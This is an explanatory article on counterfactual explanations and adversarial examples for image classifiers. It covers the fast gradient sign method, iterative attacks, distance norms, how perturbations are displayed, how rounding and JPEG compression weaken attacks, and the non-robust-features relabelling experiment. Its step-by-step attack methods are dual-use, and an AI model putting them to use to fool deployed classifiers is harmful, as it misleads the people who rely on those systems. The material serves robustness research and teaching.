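# Looking at and listening to counterfactual and adversarial inputs: what they show about a model

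## What are counterfactual and adversarial inputs?

Counterfactual and adversarial inputs are inputs to a machine-learning model that somebody has altered until the model gives a different answer. A counterfactual input explains a decision by showing a small change to the original that would have led to a different output, which the input's maker specifies. An adversarial input makes the model err, often through a change too small for a person to notice, and researchers use such inputs to attack models or to test how easily they fail. Researchers have made both kinds for loan applications and text as well as for images. Anyone can look at an altered picture or listen to an altered recording, and people often judge the model by what they see or hear.

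A counterfactual input can explain a decision without any account of the system's internal workings. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagined an applicant who is refused a bank loan on an annual income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have secured it. They wrote that such an explanation should ideally change the input as little as possible, to reach what philosophers of counterfactuals call the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs. They added that several nearby alternatives may help a person more than the single nearest one.

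The standard example of an adversarial input comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They added a faint pattern to a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled "panda", and the label changed to "gibbon". The pattern shifted each number in the image by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

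### Images, scores and distances

A computer represents an image as an array of numbers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, treat it as a block of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with a width, a height and a depth. In a colour picture, the depth is three layers, one each for red, green and blue. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit that measures 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers. Many researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

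A classifier is a function, f, that takes these numbers and assigns the image to one of several classes. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. It assigns the image to the class with the highest logit.

The gradient with respect to the input has one entry for every number in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which an output of the model, such as a logit, changes as that number increases slightly and all the others stay fixed. Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the model's weights. When someone alters an input, only the image changes and the weights stay the same.

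The change added to the picture x is the perturbation, δ, so the altered picture is x + δ. Calling a perturbation small requires a measure of size, called a norm. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of every pixel's squared change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. Shifting a hundred pixels by 0.1 each and shifting one pixel from black (0) to white (1) both have an L2 size of 1, but their L∞ sizes are 0.1 and 1. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size a researcher allows under the chosen norm. Carlini and Wagner compared attacks under several norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and warned that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person.

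### One step along the gradient

Three pixels are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier separates class A from class B with the score

f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.2

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are pixel values between 0 and 1. A positive score means A and a negative score means B. (With only two classes, a single score can stand for the difference between two logits.) The picture x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.3, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of about 57% for A. Let A be the correct class.

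Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step way of spoiling such an answer, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, c))

Here c is the correct class and L is the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. For most classifiers, L is the negative logarithm of the probability given to c. The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Taking the sign keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss.

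In the example, the score's gradient is (2, −3, 1). The loss for A grows as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are minus, plus and minus. With ε = 0.1, the picture becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Its score is now 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.3, so the classifier outputs B. The score has fallen by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × 6.

That last product explains why the method does so much damage to real images. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts its score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the budget per pixel stays fixed. If the picture in the example had 784 pixels and the average weight were still 2, a change of one 8-bit level per pixel would move the score by about 6, while only 0.3 separates the two answers. They tried the step on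 a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The step is the most damaging change the L∞ budget allows against a linear classifier, but it only approximates the most damaging change against a deep network, and that approximation rests on their hypothesis that such networks behave in a largely linear way.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted version, in which the attacker computes the loss for a chosen class and subtracts the step to make that class more probable. Either version can push some pixels outside the permitted range. A program then sets those pixels to the nearest permitted value, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls value-clipping.

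### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step at a smaller size. After each step they recomputed the gradient at the new picture and clipped every pixel to within ε of its original value. In the three-pixel case, a step of 0.02 lowers the score by 0.12 each time, from 0.30 to 0.18, then 0.06, then −0.06. The answer flips on the third step, at (0.54, 0.46, 0.44), when each pixel has moved 0.06 of the allowed 0.1. After the fifth step, clipping would keep the pixels from moving any further.

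Repeating the step doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Five steps of 0.02 end where one step of 0.1 does. A deep network's gradient changes with the input, so recomputing it matters. Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 photographs with a network called Inception v3. Even at the smallest budget, the single step halved the accuracy of the network's top guess. At very large budgets, it distorted the images so much that people could not recognise them either. The repeated method found much finer perturbations, which caused more misclassifications and left the image intact. In a targeted variant, they pushed each image towards the class that the network had rated least likely, to get more interesting mistakes than one breed of sled dog for another. At fairly small budgets, this caused errors on most of the images that the network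 had classified correctly. They kept their later experiments to budgets of at most 16 levels out of 255, where a viewer sees little or no noise.

None of these methods guarantees an error. Kurakin and colleagues said so, and called all of their outputs "adversarial images" anyway.

### The shared optimisation problem

The gradient-sign step fixes a budget and does as much harm as it can within it. One can also ask for the smallest change that produces a given answer. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the form that researchers on both kinds of input have used:

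minimise, over all possible x′: d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

The original input is x, and x′ is a candidate replacement. The first term, d(x, x′), is the distance between them, for example in the L2 norm. The model's output for the candidate is f(x′), the desired output is y, and d′ measures how far apart those outputs are. The number λ sets the relative weight of staying close to x and getting the desired output.

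Suppose that, in the three-pixel example, d is the squared L2 distance, d′ is the squared difference in score, and the target score is −0.1, slightly inside class B. With λ = 0.1, the best compromise moves the picture a distance of 0.062 and leaves the score at 0.067, still in class A, so the search fails. With λ = 1, the picture moves 0.100 and the score drops to −0.073, which is in class B. In practice, one adjusts λ until the answer changes. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) instead multiplies the distance term by λ in its version for counterfactuals, so a large λ there favours staying close to the original input. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) also gives the problem in a stricter form, which minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) being exactly the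 wanted output.

The choice of d largely determines what the altered picture looks like. The changes below are the smallest that bring the three-pixel picture to the border between A and B, where the score is zero and any further change in the same direction flips the answer. The L1 norm, which is favoured in the literature on loans, is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Norm minimised | Change to pixels 1, 2, 3 | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size |
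|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −0.050, +0.050, −0.050 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.150 |
| L2 | −0.043, +0.064, −0.021 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.129 |
| L1 | 0, +0.100, 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Minimising L∞ spreads an equal change over every pixel, while minimising L1 puts the whole change into the one pixel with the largest weight. Each row is the closest alternative by its own measure. Someone who saw only the L1 picture might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores pixels 1 and 3. The model is the same in all three rows, so a viewer needs to know the norm before interpreting where a change falls.

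### Are they the same thing?

The same formula yields both kinds of input, so they may not really be distinct. Wachter and colleagues conceded that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought the two differed in practice. They argued that people who make adversarial examples use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many variables, and that the resulting pictures do not belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept the equivalence but reject both of these distinctions. Against the first, they cite attacks that change a single pixel. Such a change is as sparse as possible and plainly visible, but it still explains nothing. Against the second, they cite adversarial pictures that Kurakin and colleagues printed and then photographed, which still fooled classifiers.

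The same computation can produce a helpful sentence for a loan applicant and a baffling picture for an image classifier. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to whether the changed quantities mean something to people. People already reason with income and age, but not with the redness of one particular pixel, so telling somebody that a photograph counts as "building" because of that pixel is useless. They think a satisfactory explanation of an image classifier would have to refer to meaningful quantities inside the network, if any exist. In their invented example, a hidden unit that responds to hubcaps has a value of 0.32, and the image would have counted as "car" had the value been 0.87. They doubt that researchers can find such units reliably, since many units respond to unrelated things, such as both cats and cars.

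Pawelczyk and colleagues later proved part of this equivalence. For models whose score is locally linear, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks return identical answers at certain settings. If set to stop at the border, all three would return the L2 row of the table above. The experiments covered tabular data such as lending records. The theorem concerns the search procedures and doesn't settle what to call their results.

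Freiesleben thinks counterfactual and adversarial inputs really are different, and his main argument is about error. The model must misclassify an adversarial input, meaning that it gives a different label from the one a competent person would give. A counterfactual need not be misclassified. He asks the reader to imagine a perfect digit classifier, one that is right about every input that has a right answer. Starting from a picture of a 3, one could still search for the nearest picture that the classifier calls 9, and would find a 9 that resembles the 3. That picture is a counterfactual but not an adversarial input, because the classifier has labeled it correctly. Since this classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial inputs, the two cannot be the same thing.

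Freiesleben adds a condition about distance, which he considers less important. A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial input only has to be within whatever ε the attacker allows. Suppose a higher salary would be enough to get an applicant the loan, but the bank shows her a slightly more distant alternative in which her gender is also different. She will think the change of gender helped, although it had no effect. The same problem arises with pictures. The gradient-sign step with ε = 0.1 moved every pixel in the example twice as far as necessary, and a viewer of the result cannot tell which part of the change was unnecessary. Freiesleben therefore has reservations about using such gradient steps to produce explanations.

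Freiesleben illustrates the distinction with handwritten digits. A postal service uses a classifier to read the numbers on parcels and loses €5 for every parcel that goes astray. One pair of pictures shows a 6 and a version with the lower-left line altered, which the classifier reads as a 5. A person would agree with the new reading, and the postal service might infer that its classifier relies on sensible strokes. Another pair shows a 0 and the same 0 with stray dots around it, which the classifier also reads as a 5. A person still sees a 0, so this input is adversarial, and a fraudster could stick it on a parcel. Freiesleben took the pictures from two publications that used separate networks, and the legible counterfactuals came from a method designed to make them realistic. The pictures therefore illustrate his definitions well but do not establish that a single classifier behaved in both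 ways.

Freiesleben thinks several of the rival ways of distinguishing counterfactuals from adversarial examples depend too much on circumstance. Verma and colleagues distinguish the two by their aims. An attacker wants a change nobody perceives, while an explainer wants a short list of realistic changes. Freiesleben replies that aims belong to users, and that an attacker may want realism too. He agrees with Browne and Swift that the difference is one of meaning, but objects to their account of it. He points out that some researchers have built imperceptible attacks on loan data, where the variables are meaningful, by altering the ones that experts consider irrelevant, and that others have produced what appear to be meaningful counterfactuals for images without first extracting concepts from the network.

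Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish the search from its result. Browne and Swift are right that nothing in the formula separates counterfactual from adversarial inputs, and Freiesleben does not dispute it. His criterion applies after the search, when someone compares the model's new answer with the truth. He admits that he has no formal account of misclassification and must rely on human labels. He also suggests why searches on images so often end in error. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with a different label will therefore probably be unlike anything the model was trained on, and the model's answers on such inputs are unreliable.

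By his definition, whether an altered picture of a six is adversarial depends on whether it still looks like a six, so somebody has to look at it. If people cannot agree on what it shows, it has no true label and cannot be adversarial.

### Why pictures and sounds are a special case

A counterfactual for a loan is a row of figures, which somebody has to put into words before it explains anything. Freiesleben points out that image and sound data need no such translation, because the altered data can be shown as a picture or played as a sound. This partly answers the complaint that pixels are meaningless. A person learns nothing from the redness of one pixel, but may see from eight hundred pixels together that a stroke is missing from the lower left of a six. The viewer supplies the concept "stroke" without help from the network.

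The more familiar pictures in this field are heatmaps, or saliency maps, which colour the regions of an image that contribute strongly to some output or to some unit inside the network. In the three-pixel example, a map of gradient sizes would read 2, 3, 1, with the middle pixel brightest. It shows where the model is sensitive, but not whether the pixel would have to become lighter or darker to change the answer, by how much, or whether the other two would need to change with it. (Keeping the signs of the gradient would restore the direction, but not the distance.) On the six, a bright patch at the lower left would be compatible with a model that responds to the presence of the stroke, to its thickness, or merely to dark ink in that corner. An altered six that the classifier labels a five, by contrast, shows one particular change that is enough to change the answer.

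Verma and colleagues note that counterfactuals don't show which feature was the main reason for the original decision, and they list Grad-CAM, a common heatmap technique for image classifiers, among the methods that address that question. A counterfactual image also shows only one of many changes that would cross the model's decision boundary, and the table of norms shows how much those changes can differ for the same model.

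People can also inspect an input directly and not understand what they see. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the optimal perturbation for the linear classifier of 3s and 7s. It consists of the sign of each of the model's weights, so it accurately shows which way each pixel pushes the decision. They remarked that a human observer would not readily recognise it as having anything to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

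## How is a changed image displayed for inspection?

A perturbation that changes a classifier's answer is often too faint to see, so anyone who wants to inspect it must choose how to display it. They can show the original and altered images side by side, alternate them on a screen, amplify the difference between them, show a series of intermediate images, or plot the perturbation's frequencies. All of these displays omit some information, and some add visual artifacts.

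### Side by side and in alternation

A printed pair of the original and altered images lets a viewer judge what the altered one depicts better than the other displays do. On Freiesleben's criterion, that judgement decides whether the classifier has made a mistake. A pair shows large changes well, such as a missing stroke in a handwritten six, but it shows small changes badly because the viewer has to remember one picture while looking at the other. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that the eye has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field. At 61 cm, the viewing distance in their experiment, that covers roughly 5 cm of the screen. When the two pictures look identical, the viewer cannot tell whether the classifier reacted to something invisible or the printer lost the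 change.

Alternating the two images spares the viewer from having to remember one while looking at the other. A program shows both in the same place and swaps them a few times a second, so unchanged pixels stay still while changed ones flicker. The viewer sees at once where the change is and still has the photograph for context. But alternation doesn't amplify the change, so a person may not notice a difference of one level in 255. It also doesn't work in print, and it needs exact alignment, since a shift of a single pixel makes every edge flicker.

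### The difference image

A difference image shows the perturbation alone. A program subtracts the original from the altered image, multiplies the result by a display gain and adds it to mid-grey:

displayed value = 128 + gain × δ

Suppose a pixel at 120 of 255 rises by 2, to 122. Few people could tell those two greys apart. In a difference image with a gain of 30, the pixel appears as 128 + 30 × 2 = 188, a light grey, and a fall of 2 would appear as 68, a dark grey. The result doesn't depend on the starting value of 120, so a viewer who has only the difference image can't tell whether a bright speck lies on an animal's ear or on the wall behind it.

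Any fixed gain can show only a limited range of changes. At a gain of 30, a rise of 5 levels exceeds 255 and is displayed as pure white, the same as a rise of 50. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a gain of 10 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that first demonstrated adversarial images for neural networks. They shifted the values by 128 and clamped any that fell outside 0 to 255. At that gain, clamping begins at a change of 13 levels, but a change of 2 appears as only a slightly lighter or darker grey.

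Plotting software can set the gain automatically by showing the lowest value as black and the highest as white. The table gives the displayed value of the same changes under four treatments. The last two columns assume that the largest rise and the largest fall are equal in size.

| Change, in levels | Gain 30 around grey 128 | Absolute value, gain 30 | Automatic, largest change 2 | Automatic, largest change 16 |
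|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 0 | 255 | – | 0 |
| −2 | 68 | 60 | 0 | 112 |
| 0 | 128 | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| +2 | 188 | 60 | 255 | 143 |
| +16 | 255 | 255 | – | 255 |

After automatic scaling, a difference image doesn't show the budget, because the weaker perturbation is multiplied by about 64 and the stronger one by about 8. If both have the same pattern, their difference images are identical, even though the stronger perturbation is eight times the size of the weaker one and may be plainly visible on the photograph. This is especially likely with the gradient-sign step, because nearly all of its changes are the same size.

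Lopsided changes can also mislead the viewer. If the changes run from −2 to +6, automatic scaling shows an unchanged pixel at 64, and a viewer who expects mid-grey to mean "no change" will think the whole background became darker. A single extreme pixel also hides small changes elsewhere. If one pixel rises by 100 and another falls by 100, a change of 2 shifts the display by less than three levels, so that part of the picture looks flat.

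Some difference images show absolute values, which discard the sign. In the table, −2 and +2 both appear as 60. For a handwritten digit, added ink then looks the same as erased ink, and the viewer may have wanted to tell them apart. Szegedy and colleagues used magnified absolute values in another figure of the same work.

Colour also makes the display ambiguous, because a pixel can look green either when its green value rises or when its red and blue values fall. With a gain of 30, a rise of 2 in green alone gives (128, 188, 128), and a fall of 2 in both red and blue, with green fixed, gives (68, 128, 68). Averaging the three layers into a grey picture is worse, because a rise of 2 in red then cancels a fall of 2 in green and the pixel seems not to have changed.

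### The panda figure

The best-known picture of a perturbation is the middle panel of the panda figure by Goodfellow and colleagues. The left panel is the original photograph, which GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and the right panel is the altered photograph, which it labelled "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The middle panel is a square of vivid coloured speckle with ".007 ×" printed in front of it. The label "nematode" and a confidence of 8.2% appear under the speckle, and are evidently GoogLeNet's best guess for the speckle alone.

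The middle panel shows the sign of the gradient before it is multiplied by the budget. Each entry is −1 or +1 (or, rarely, 0). If a program draws −1 as 0 and +1 as 255, every pixel takes one of eight saturated colours, depending on which of its three layers go up. The change that Goodfellow and colleagues added to the image was about one level in 255, so the panel amplifies it roughly 128 times. At its true scale around mid-grey, the pattern would have values of 127 and 129 and look like a plain grey square.

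The figure's middle image shows the noise at more than a hundred times the strength that was added to the panda photograph. A careful reader can work this out from the printed multiplication, but the figure often circulates without an explanation. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints it with a caption that describes the middle image as "a very small amount of carefully constructed noise". The amount added was very small, but adding the image as printed would hide the panda.

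Two accounts of the perturbation budget also seem to conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues equate 0.007 with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers. Elsayed and colleagues describe the same perturbation as smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, and so impossible to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file. Rounding may explain the discrepancy. If the converted pixels ran from −1 to 1, one level would be 2/255, or 0.0078, and a change of 0.007 would be nine tenths of a level. A program that rounds to the nearest whole number would store that as a full level, but one that drops the decimals would lose every increase and keep every decrease. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two levels, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a budget.

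### Strips of intermediate images

An interpolation strip shows x + tδ for several values of t between 0 and 1, usually with the classifier's output under each frame. It shows how much of the change was needed to alter the predicted class. For the gradient-sign step in the three-pixel example, the score would reach zero at t = 0.5.

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, printed a similar row for a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, with gradient-sign perturbations of increasing size. The OverFeat network gave the unaltered photograph a probability of 0.99 for "agama". With a perturbation of one level, it gave 0.93 to "rock crab" and 0.00006 to "agama". At five and ten levels, the probability of "agama" was close to zero, and the authors remarked that the noise had become apparent. The row shows that the classification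 changed well before the perturbation was large enough for a person to see.

When a perturbation is small, the steps in a strip may be too fine for an image file to store. If every pixel changes by one level, the frame at t = 0.25 rounds to the original and the frame at t = 0.75 rounds to the finished version, so the strip contains only two different pictures. Large changes cause a different problem. When a stroke moves, the intermediate frames show a faint stroke in both the old and new places. The strip also follows a straight line between the two images, but the search that produced the altered image may have taken another route.

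### The frequency spectrum

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, from broad bands to stripes one pixel wide. A plot of the patterns' strengths shows whether a perturbation is mainly broad patches or fine speckle, which is hard to judge by eye. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a common layout, with the broadest patterns at the centre and the finest at the edges, and averages about 2,000 perturbations in each plot.

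A plot of strengths doesn't show which part of the photograph the perturbation altered. The transform also yields a phase for each wave, which records where its stripes fall, and nobody can reconstruct the perturbation without the phases. Averaging over many images also hides features specific to one image. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) compares both the strengths and the phases of the normal image with those of the adversarial one.

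The choice of scale matters as much here as in a difference image. Natural photographs have far more strength in broad patterns than in fine ones, which is why that work measures changes in strength as percentages. Suppose a perturbation adds 10 units at every frequency to a photograph that has 1,000 units at a low frequency and 20 at a high one. The perturbation is flat when plotted in units, but a plot in percentages shows 1% at the low frequency and 50% at the high one, which makes the change look like mostly fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) gives both descriptions for an ordinarily trained model, and they are compatible. One passage reports that the perturbations are more concentrated at high frequencies relative to natural images, and a caption describes them as uniformly distributed across frequencies.

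According to the same work, removing from the input the high frequencies seen in such plots does not make the classifier robust, because perturbations at almost any other frequency can fool it too.

A perturbation's spectrum also depends on the model and dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that perturbations for ordinary classifiers lay towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but in the low and middle range on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that perturbations closely follow the frequencies to which the attacked model is most sensitive, and that this sensitivity peaks at medium and high frequencies for ordinary ImageNet models. The two ImageNet results don't match well, perhaps partly because the first paper used a cosine transform of the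 gradients and the second a Fourier measure of sensitivity.

### What changes between the model and the viewer

All of these displays rely on the viewer seeing the same image the classifier received. In practice, several steps separate the two images, and any of them can change the perturbation or undo its effect.

Clipping alters the perturbation before it is displayed. A pixel at 250 cannot rise by 16, so it stops at 255 and the difference image shows a rise of 5. In a pure white sky, every increase disappears and only the decreases remain. The difference image then has a sky-shaped patch with half its specks missing, and a viewer might wrongly suppose that the classifier had treated the sky differently. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling their photographs to run from 40 to 215 before adding perturbations of 32 or 40 levels. The rescaling lowered the contrast, since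 the photographs kept only 175 of their 255 levels.

The changed image must then be rounded, because a search usually treats pixels as real numbers and an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers. *DMS* (2024) lists three usual ways of converting them: rounding up, dropping the decimals, and rounding to the nearest whole number. All three can fail on the three-pixel example. Suppose a search follows the L2 direction just past the border and stops in class B, at a score of −0.001. The pixel levels are then 142.04, 118.45 and 122.02.

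| Conversion | Stored pixels | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142.04, 118.45, 122.02 | −0.001 | B |
| Nearest whole number | 142, 118, 122 | +0.004 | A |
| Decimals dropped | 142, 118, 122 | +0.004 | A |
| All rounded up | 143, 119, 123 | +0.004 | A |
| Only the second pixel rounded up | 142, 119, 122 | −0.008 | B |

The last row keeps the altered answer because the direction of rounding is chosen separately for each pixel. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats this choice as a search problem. With two options for each pixel, a greyscale digit of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible roundings, too many to try. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner rounded to the nearest whole number and, where that weakened the result, changed one pixel value at a time until they had restored it. They report that this repair never failed, and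 they count an attack as successful only if it works after rounding.

Rounding pixels to whole numbers does the most damage to the smallest perturbations. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that searches that stop just beyond the border of the true class are the most exposed, because rounding sometimes moves the image back across it. In its tests, two attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, failed with whole-number pixels in cases where they succeeded with real numbers. Counterfactual explanations also tend to end near the border, so rounding can be a problem for them too.

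Saving a changed image as a JPEG changes it again. Dziugaite and colleagues perturbed the photographs in the ImageNet validation set and saved them as JPEGs at quality 75. For the unaltered photographs, OverFeat gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of one level lowered the average for that label to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. At five and ten levels, compression made almost no difference.

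They also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have produced the same recovery. They took the changes that compression had made to each image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the perturbed image. The probability of the original label fell even further, so the recovery depended on how JPEG arranges its changes, though they did not claim to know why.

Saving a changed image as a JPEG can weaken its adversarial effect, even at a high quality setting. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), a paper on JPEG as a defence, reports that the effect dropped most steeply when uncompressed images were first converted to JPEGs at quality 100, which hardly compresses them. Compression can also spoil a difference image. Subtracting two JPEG copies leaves the compression errors of both in the result, and a gain of 30 makes them conspicuous.

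Resizing is easy to overlook because the picture still looks the same. Dziugaite and colleagues scaled each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels and gave the network only the central 221 by 221 square, so a reader shown the whole photograph sees areas the network never received. Shrinking a picture can also remove some parts of the perturbation and keep others. If four neighbouring pixels change by +2, −2, +2 and −2, averaging them into one pixel reduces the change to zero, but if all four change by +2, the averaged pixel also changes by +2. A shrunken difference image can therefore look smoother than the perturbation is.

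For these reasons, a confidence computed during the search may not apply to the published picture. The researcher should save the altered image in a lossless format such as PNG, reopen the file, repeat the model's cropping and scaling, and run the classifier again. The researcher should also compute the difference image from the reopened files. If the classifier returns its original answer, the saved picture is neither a counterfactual nor an adversarial input, even though it looks identical to the image that changed the answer during the search.

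Kurakin and colleagues measure such losses across a set of images with a "destruction rate". They take the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the perturbation and wrongly after it, then compute the share that regain the correct label after a further transformation. If 80 images qualify and 20 regain the correct label when saved as JPEGs, the rate is 25%.

### What a caption must state

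A reader can interpret an altered image only with facts that the image doesn't contain. The caption should give the norm and the budget, with the scale of the pixel values, because 0.007 can mean one level or nearly two. For a difference image, it should give the gain and the colour mapping: which colour stands for no change, whether the values are signed, and whether the software clipped them or chose the scale automatically. It should give the label and confidence before and after the change, measured on the saved files. An invented caption might read:

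"This is the first image in the test set. The L∞ budget allows each pixel value to change by at most 2 levels out of 255. The difference image shows the signed change multiplied by 30, with unchanged pixels at grey 128. The model labels the original image 'three' with a score of 0.97 and the changed image 'seven' with a score of 0.88. Both scores were measured on the saved PNG files."

The last item, how the researcher selected the example, is the easiest to leave out. Szegedy and colleagues said in their caption that they chose their examples strictly at random, and they gave the average distortion along with the gain. Dziugaite and colleagues gave no reason for choosing the agama. After JPEG compression, its probability returned to 0.96, almost the original 0.99, while the average over the validation set recovered only from below 0.15 to just over 0.4. A reader who saw only the agama would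 greatly overestimate how reliably compression repairs these images.

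## Why do adversarial changes look like noise, and what do they contain?

The perturbation that fools an ordinary classifier usually looks like coloured static when amplified for display. This is partly because nothing in the search favours smooth patterns, and partly because the classifier responds to fine detail that people ignore. The static can still contain real information about the class, but some perturbations contain none, and distinguishing the two kinds requires further experiments on classifiers.

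### Where the grain comes from

The search for an altered image weighs the size of the change against the model's output, and neither depends on whether the change forms a shape. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation leaves its L1, L2 and L∞ sizes the same, so a neat stroke is penalized exactly as much as the same change scattered over the picture. Only the gradient determines where the change goes.

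A smooth pattern would usually shift a classifier's score less than a speckled one with the same limit on how much each pixel can change. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have weights of +3, −2, +2 and −1 in the score. If each pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, together they raise it by 8ε. If all four must move the same way, as in a smooth patch, the weights mostly cancel and the shift is only 2ε, so the pixel changes would have to be four times as large to have the same effect. If all four weights were positive, the best perturbation would be smooth, so the speckle also reflects the model's sensitivity, which often changes sign from one pixel to the next.

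The perturbation looks like random noise but moves the score much more than random noise of the same size. In the earlier 784-pixel example, changing every pixel by one level in the right direction moved the score by about 6. If the directions are random and every weight is +2 or −2, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.2. The ratio between these two shifts is 28, the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image.

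This arithmetic explains how faint changes can add up, but not why classifiers have such weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found several earlier explanations incomplete. Some theorists argue that in a space with enough dimensions, any decision boundary must pass close to a large share of the inputs. Ilyas and colleagues reply that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. They also doubt that linearity, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, is the whole cause, because less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

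Their own explanation is that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns these patterns along with ears and tails. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) welcomed related evidence from Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who described classifiers that learn to label photographs from their high-frequency part alone. But perturbations are not always fine-grained. In the frequency studies described above, those for ImageNet classifiers lay partly in the low and middle frequencies.

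### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they measure a feature in two ways:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) that the budget allows

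To illustrate the difference, suppose dogs are labeled +1 and cats −1. A feature for ear shape equals 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and an attack within the budget can change it by only 0.1. Its usefulness is 1 without an attack and 0.9 under attack. A second feature measures a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels. It averages 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, but an attack with the same budget can change it by 2 because so many pixels contribute. Its usefulness falls from 0.5 to −1.5, so under attack it becomes evidence for the wrong class.

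The texture is a non-robust feature, meaning that it predicts the class in real data but a tiny perturbation can reverse it. A classifier that uses both texture and ear shape will be easier to fool than one that uses ear shape alone, but it will also be more accurate on ordinary photographs if ear shape is sometimes hard to see.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with training sets in which, as far as a person can see, the labels are wrong. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, which gathers some of the ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dog, bird and insect. The procedure had four steps:

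1. They trained an ordinary classifier, a network of the widely used ResNet-50 design, on the original photographs.
2. They chose a target class for each training photograph and perturbed the photograph towards that class in 100 small steps. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.
3. They stored the perturbed photograph with the target class as its label, so that a picture of a cat might now have the label "dog" while still looking like a cat.
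4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures only, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each number by about two levels out of 255.

In one version the target class was random. In the other, every photograph received the label of the next class in the list, with the last class wrapping around to the first. The table gives the share of unaltered test photographs that each new classifier labelled correctly.

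| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes are dogs. If the test set has the same proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Neither relabelled training set would have encouraged always answering "dog", though, since it was no longer the dominant label in either.

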